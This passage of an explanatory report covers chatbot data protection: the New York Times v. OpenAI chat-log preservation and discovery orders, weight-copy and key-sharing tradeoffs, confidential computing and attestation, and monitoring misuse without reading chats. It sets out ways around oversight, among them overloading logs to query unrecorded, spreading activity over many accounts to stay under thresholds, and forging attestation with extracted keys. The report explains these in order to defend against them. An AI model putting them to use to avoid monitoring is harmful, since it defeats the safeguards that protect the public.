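| Conversation logs | Binding duty: GDPR | Binding duty: GDPR | Binding duty: GDPR |
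| Unpublished weights of the most capable models | Binding duty: AI Act, Article 55 | Binding duty: AI Act, Article 55 | Voluntary standard: SP 800-53 |
| Other unpublished weights | Voluntary standard: SP 800-53; binding if they contain personal data | Voluntary standard: SP 800-53; binding for high-risk systems once Article 15 applies | Voluntary standard: SP 800-53 |
| Published weights | No rule found, unless they contain personal data | Voluntary standard: SP 800-53 | No rule found |

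## Where do the three requirements conflict?

The GDPR requires a company to delete personal data it no longer needs, but a court can order the company to keep that data as evidence. Deleting a chat prevents it from leaking but also prevents anyone from consulting it. Chatbot providers face similar choices about how many copies of the weights to hold, whether to process chats where their own staff can't read them, and how much to let outsiders inspect.

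### The order to keep deleted chats

Deleting conversation logs quickly protects users from thieves, nosy employees and lawyers, and people expect it when they press "delete". Keeping logs longer helps a provider recognise repeat offenders and lets a court find out what a chatbot told people. The copyright case against OpenAI has tested both arguments.

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that it copied millions of the newspaper's articles and that ChatGPT repeats some of them to users. Other publishers and a group of authors have similar claims in the same federal court in New York. ChatGPT's logs are the obvious place to look for repeated articles, so in January 2025 the publishers asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting them.

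Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who supervises the exchange of evidence, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. She asked whether it could set aside the chats that users wanted deleted, or make them anonymous. OpenAI objected that users had asked for deletion and that privacy laws around the world provide for such requests. By May the company still hadn't told her whether it would save any of these chats without an order, and a letter from the publishers suggested that it was deleting a significant number. In her *Order* of 13 May (Wang, 2025), she therefore directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all the logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

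Wang thought it was too early to weigh the burden against the benefit, according to *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Duane Morris. Waiting makes sense for evidence, because a court can allow a saved chat to be deleted later but can't bring back a deleted one. But users are at risk as soon as the extra copy exists.

The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most developers' traffic, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or developers with zero-retention agreements, whose prompts OpenAI never stored. OpenAI kept the saved chats separate from its other data, and only a small, audited legal and security team could open them.

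OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider and then appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who rejected its request on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he reasoned that the court could infer that some users delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Most people surely delete chats for other reasons. But the publishers' expert estimated that only 0.001% to 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations involved their work, so a few thousand deletions meant to hide infringement could noticeably change the count of relevant chats.

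OpenAI's general duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still requires OpenAI to keep the chats it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI must also keep saving chats from accounts linked to a list of web domains that the publishers chose, wherever the user is. If an American deleted a chat about an illness in June 2025, OpenAI's legal archive may therefore still hold a copy.

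### Twenty million chats for the plaintiffs

The publishers also wanted to read logs. In May 2025 they proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with identifying details removed. In October the two sides disputed the terms of that agreement. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats, but the publishers demanded the whole sample, and Wang granted their request in November.

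OpenAI (2025) objected in a brief to Stein that its software for removing names, contact details and identifying numbers wasn't designed to remove private information that doesn't identify anyone, such as a trading strategy or a medical history. Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its own staff's chats with OpenAI's models, and OpenAI asked why people with no part in the case deserved less protection. It also cited *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, in which the appeal court faulted a judge for ordering the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped calls without limiting it to the relevant ones.

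As an alternative, OpenAI proposed handing over only the chats that shared runs of words with the publishers' articles. For the rest, software would sort conversations by type and report only the totals. The publishers estimated that between 200 and 1,200 chats in the sample of 20 million would be relevant.

Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026, and National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) gives his reasons. He found that chats unrelated to the news still matter because OpenAI's "fair use" defence depends partly on how people use ChatGPT. In his view, three safeguards were enough to protect users: the cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifiers, and a court order limiting what the plaintiffs can do with the data. He also found that no rule required the least intrusive method. He said the wiretap case was different because the callers there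 had been recorded secretly, while ChatGPT's users had given their text to OpenAI voluntarily.

OpenAI's argument about users' privacy is stronger, since a court order can punish misuse of a chat but can't make a lawyer forget it. But the publishers had good reason to distrust a search that OpenAI wrote and ran, because they would have no way to tell what it had missed.

OpenAI delivered the sample in December with more than 19 billion redactions, or almost 1,000 per conversation. Judge Wang called the volume "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo the work with less redaction, as Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*. OpenAI delivered a second version on 22 January. No setting of the redaction tool would have satisfied both sides, because the details that show whether ChatGPT repeated an article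 appear in the same sentences as the details that make a chat private.

### What has happened since January 2026

In March Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs. The logs date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She told the two sides to agree on how to remove identifiers this time.

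In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. The News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that the company kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order, so that more than a million conversations, about 5% of the chosen sample, had to be replaced. A processing error led to another 731,402 replacements. They also allege that OpenAI told the court it couldn't search its logs for their articles when it already had tools to do so. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury that the company deleted billions of logs. The public copy of the motion blacks out most of the testimony behind the claim about search tools, so outsiders can't judge that claim.

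OpenAI denies that it broke the preservation order or misrepresented its ability to search (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*), and it accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*). The press had reported no decision on the sanctions motion by early December. The main question, whether training on the articles was fair use, was also still open in November. That month, Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, put the number of works at stake at 10.8 million.

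### Ways to keep less and still have evidence

One approach is to search chats before deleting them. The publishers point out that OpenAI stores logs in searchable form for about 30 days before it deletes or compresses them. A neutral expert could run an agreed search during that time and save only the matches. The search would miss articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased, and nobody could run a better search later on the chats that weren't saved.

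A provider could also save a small random sample of all chats before users have a chance to delete any. The sample has to be large if the thing to be counted is rare. For n chats, of which a share p is relevant:

expected matches = n × p

typical random error ≈ √(n × p)

At the publishers' lower estimate (p = 0.00001), a sample of 20 million contains about 200 matches, with an error of about 14, or 7%. A sample of one million contains about ten, with an error of about three, or 32%. Twenty million is therefore a reasonable sample size for this purpose. If there are ten billion chats, one in 500 stays in a sealed archive and deletion works as promised for the rest. The provider would have to tell users about the archive and, under European law, would need a good reason to keep it.

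Providers also face a conflict over whether to keep old training sets. A provider needs the original text to retrain a poisoned model, and a plaintiff needs it to prove copying. Book authors suing OpenAI plan their own motion over the company's alleged destruction of data about books. But an old training set contains addresses and phone numbers that people have asked the provider to erase.

The provider can delete a document's text but keep its hash and source. Someone who has the original can then calculate its hash to show that the document was in the training set. The hash can't be used for retraining, and the check fails if the stored copy differed from the original by even one character. Plain hashes of short entries, such as phone numbers and email addresses, are easy to match by guessing, which the provider can prevent by mixing a secret key into each hash.

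### Many copies of the weights or few

Copies make a chatbot more reliable and give thieves more places to try. Suppose each site works 99.9% of the time and has a 2% chance of losing its weights to a thief in a given year, that any one site can carry all the traffic, and that both kinds of trouble strike the sites independently:

| Sites | Expected time with every site down, per year | Chance of at least one theft |
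|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 hours | 2% |
| 2 | 32 seconds | 4% |
| 3 | Under a second | 5.9% |
| 10 | Practically none | 18.3% |

The 2% figure is only an illustration, and thefts, like outages, are not independent, because a thief who finds a flaw in one site may be able to use it on all of them. Even so, the second site removes nearly all the downtime that copies can remove, while each additional site raises the chance of a theft.

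Hosting the model at many sites makes written replies only slightly faster. Light takes about 100 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometres through glass fibre and back. A reply of 500 tokens at 50 tokens per second takes ten seconds to write, so a data centre that far away makes it about 1% slower. The delay matters more in spoken conversation, and it adds about 20 seconds in total for an agent that sends 200 requests in a row.

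There are stronger reasons to run a model in several places. Customers may need their data to stay in their own country, and a single building may not have enough processors. Anthropic also sells Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which lets customers switch if one fails but means Anthropic has to trust the staff and systems of more companies. Even a single large data centre holds many copies of the weights. If a model with a trillion weights needs 13 graphics processors, 100,000 processors hold about 7,700 copies in memory.

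Strict protection costs money and slows staff down. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that store them. If 50 researchers a day each wait an hour for a second person's approval, the company loses about six person-days of work each day. Giving them a narrow interface for running tests without touching the weights file avoids most of that wait, but someone has to extend it whenever researchers need a new kind of test.

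Limits on outgoing data also slow recovery. If a provider loses a site and can send only 1 megabit per second, copying a trillion one-byte weights to a new site would take 93 days, as long as it would take a thief to steal them. Copying them in half an hour would require about 4.4 gigabits per second, and a thief using that connection could steal them just as quickly.

The provider can ease this conflict by placing encrypted copies at the standby sites in advance and sending only the key in an emergency. The key is 256 bits long, so the limit hardly delays it. Each site's key server would release the key only after the hardware there proved, by attestation, that it was running approved software. Decryption and protected memory slow the machine somewhat. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) found in speed tests that typical chatbot requests took less than 7% longer, and that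 the difference almost disappeared for large models and long texts.

An encryption key has to be both secret and available, since losing it means losing every copy it protects. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key so that, for example, any three of five people can restore it. A program picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the value of the key, and gives each person a different point elsewhere on the curve. Any three people can work out the key, because three points determine a parabola. Two people learn nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a parabola that passes through their two points.

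If each holder independently has a 5% chance of losing what they hold and a 5% chance of letting a thief copy it, the results are:

| How the provider stores the key | Chance of losing the key | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 5% | 5% |
| Two copies | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Five shares, any three restore it | 0.12% | 0.12% |

The shares do better on both counts, but the provider has to reach three people before it can restart a site, possibly in the middle of the night.

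### Processing chats that the provider can't read

A provider normally has to decrypt a chat to run the model on it. Confidential computing protects the chat during that step as well. The processor sets aside an area of memory for one program and encrypts its contents, so the machine's administrators and other software can't read them.

The user also needs evidence that the machine works this way. Attestation supplies it, in roughly these steps:

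1. The chip maker puts a secret signing key into each processor and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the machine starts, the hardware hashes each piece of software before running it and combines the results into one value, called the measurement.
3. The software in the protected area creates a new pair of encryption keys and never lets the private one out.
4. The user's phone sends a random number. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the new public key and that number.
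5. The phone checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate. It checks that the number is its own, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. It then looks for the measurement in a public list of approved software.
6. If everything matches, the phone encrypts the prompt with the machine's public key. Only the software in the protected area can decrypt it, and that software encrypts the reply before sending it back.

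Each step of the measurement builds on the one before, where H is the hash function:

new measurement = H(old measurement, next piece of software)

Changing any piece therefore changes the final value. The value doesn't show whether the software is trustworthy, so somebody has to be able to examine the software. Apple addressed this in Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes the software for outside inspection and lists each version in a log that it can add to but not rewrite, and its phones send requests only to machines running a listed version. The machines keep no user data after replying and have no remote login for administrators.

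Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models and sends requests through relays that other companies operate, to hide the user's network address. The security company NCC Group examined the system between April and September 2025 and found that someone could, under certain conditions, use timing in the relays to identify who had sent a request. Google considered the risk low because so many people use the service at once. NCC Group also found three faults in the attestation software that an attacker could use to interrupt the service, and Google said it was working on fixes. NCC Group concluded overall that Google had strongly limited the exposure of users' data unless Google as a whole organisation decided otherwise.

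That exception matters because Google designs the chips, writes the software and owns the buildings. Other systems are also vulnerable to physical access. In *TEE.fail* (2025), university researchers put a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted keys that Intel's and AMD's confidential computing depends on, including keys used to sign attestation reports. With those keys, an attacker can forge a report for a machine without those protections. The attack requires physical access and control of the operating system, and the owner of a server has both.

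Confidential computing protects well against a rogue employee or a remote intruder, but less well against a provider that deliberately cheats. It also helps when a provider receives a court order, because a provider that never had readable chats has nothing useful to preserve or hand over. This is why the 2025 order did not affect OpenAI's zero-retention customers.

### Watching for misuse without reading

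A provider that can't read chats loses most of its means of investigating abuse. It can't review a suspicious conversation, and if it also can't tell who sent each request, it can't connect harmless-looking questions from the same group. Faults also become harder to find. Anthropic said its privacy controls had kept engineers from examining some of the conversations they needed to trace the three faults that affected Claude in 2025.

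Encrypted messaging services can learn about some abuse because the person who receives a threat can report it. A chatbot conversation usually has only one human participant, who won't report their own attempt to build a weapon.

The provider can run its safety classifiers inside the protected area, next to the model, where they can block a dangerous reply without alerting anyone. This handles individual requests, but the provider doesn't learn when someone keeps trying, so it can't close the account or warn the police.

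Letting the classifier raise an alarm creates a different problem, because false alarms can far outnumber true ones. Suppose people hold 100 million conversations a day and one in 100,000 is dangerous. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others raises 900 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones a day. If each alarm released the text of the chat, more than 99% of the people exposed would have done nothing wrong.

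The software could wait for several alarms before releasing anything. If an innocent person has 20 conversations a month and each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of three or more alarms is about 1.1 in a million. Among 50 million users, that is about 56 people a month. Someone who asks 20 dangerous questions would almost certainly trigger at least three alarms. But false alarms aren't spread evenly among users. A toxicologist or a crime novelist may trigger one in every other chat, and would soon be exposed.

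In 2021 Apple proposed a similar scheme for photographs. It would have checked pictures on their way to iCloud storage against a list of known child abuse images, with encryption that let Apple view the matching pictures only after about 30 matches. Critics warned that governments would demand additions to the list, and Apple dropped the plan in 2022. A classifier that recognises dangerous questions is easier to abuse in this way than a list of known pictures, because a government could ask for almost any topic to be added. Publishing the classifier would let outsiders see such a change, but it would also let attackers practise evading it.

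A per-account threshold fails against anyone who has many accounts. Alibaba's distillation campaign used more than 3,500 accounts at its peak, so each one could have stayed below any reasonable limit. Anonymous tokens prove that a request comes from a paying customer without showing which one. They let the provider cap each customer's requests, but they don't show that 3,500 customers are really one company.

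The sensible balance between privacy and monitoring depends on what the model can do. Abusers can gain little from a model that summarises messages or drafts letters, so processing its chats privately poses little risk to the public. The case for monitoring is much stronger for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's rule of storing chats with its most capable models for 30 days follows that logic, but it reduces privacy for people with sensitive legal or medical questions, who may also want the most capable model.

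### Letting outsiders check secret weights

Users of ChatGPT or Claude cannot check the integrity of the model's weights by hashing them, because they do not have the file. Publishing the weights to allow this check would remove the confidentiality that the provider has paid to protect.

The provider could publish only the hash of the weights, which identifies the file without revealing anything useful about its contents. An evaluator could test the model on the provider's premises and publish the hash of the version it tested. The machines that answer users would then attest to the hash of the file they had loaded, and the user's software would compare it with the evaluator's. A reseller that passed off another model's replies as its own, as Anthropic accuses Moonshot of doing, would fail this check.

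This lets users confirm that they have the model the evaluator tested. It doesn't show that the evaluator tested it well, or that the weights are free of backdoors. The report also has to cover the standing instructions and the software around the weights, because all three faults in Claude in 2025 occurred with an unaltered weights file. If the provider compresses the model differently for different chips, the evaluator would have to test every version or check how the provider made it.

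Zhou and colleagues found that every cryptographic or hardware defence against the provider in their survey needs the provider's cooperation to work, so customers can't set these defences up themselves. None of the seven groups of standards and regulations they compared covers service integrity from the customer's side, so none of them obliges a provider to cooperate.

So far, independent evaluators have mainly tested chatbots through their ordinary replies. The British and American governments' AI institutes tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way before its release in 2024. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this misses too much. Evaluators with the weights could use the same white-box methods as a thief and also examine the model's internal calculations, but each evaluator who held a copy would be another target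 for theft.

One proposed solution is a controlled connection, in which the evaluator's programs run on the provider's machines and the file stays there. The publishers suing OpenAI have searched its training data under a similar arrangement, on laptops in one room in San Francisco, in what Wang called "a very, very tightly controlled environment". They complained of nearly a dozen interruptions in the first week and of software that OpenAI wouldn't install. In November 2024 they reported that OpenAI's engineers had erased their search results. OpenAI replies in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that the Times had asked for the change that caused the loss, that only the folder structure on a temporary drive was wiped, and that repeating the searches would have recovered everything.

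Whoever was at fault, the evaluator's work depended on machines controlled by the company it was evaluating. An evaluator can protect itself by storing its results elsewhere and agreeing in advance on which software it may install. The same problem will arise in Illinois's annual audits from 2028, since an auditor who sees only what the company chooses to show can confirm little more than the company's own account.

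### Answering while the log is down

If the system that stores chats fails while the model still works, the provider must either keep answering without a record (failing open) or stop answering (failing closed).

If a chatbot keeps answering when its log is overloaded, someone who wants to misuse it can overload the log first and then ask their questions unrecorded. If it stops answering, anyone who overloads the log can shut down the whole service.

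A queue for saving logs in the background makes the choice rare, because the provider faces it only if the failure outlasts the queue. If users send 100 million messages an hour and each exchange takes up 5 kilobytes, an hour of logs comes to about 500 gigabytes, or half a gigabyte on each of 1,000 servers. The provider can also start to restrict the service before the space runs out.

Whether a chatbot should keep answering when it cannot save its logs depends on which record is affected. The visible history is for the user's benefit, so the chatbot can keep answering if it warns people that the chat may not be saved. Missing telemetry is no reason to stop. The safety record is a harder case. Without it, safety classifiers can still block dangerous replies, but the provider loses the evidence it would need to spot a pattern later. A general chatbot could keep answering ordinary questions,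 but switch to a less capable model and turn off its ability to run programs or search for technical documents until the safety record is working again.

Some chatbots should stop answering when they cannot log their conversations. If a hospital's chatbot recommends doses and the hospital must be able to reconstruct every recommendation, an unlogged answer is worse than a message telling the nurse to use the printed guide. But if people turn to a chatbot when they are thinking of suicide, cutting off the conversation could do more harm than a gap in the log. That chatbot should at least keep giving the number of a crisis line, which requires neither the model nor the log.
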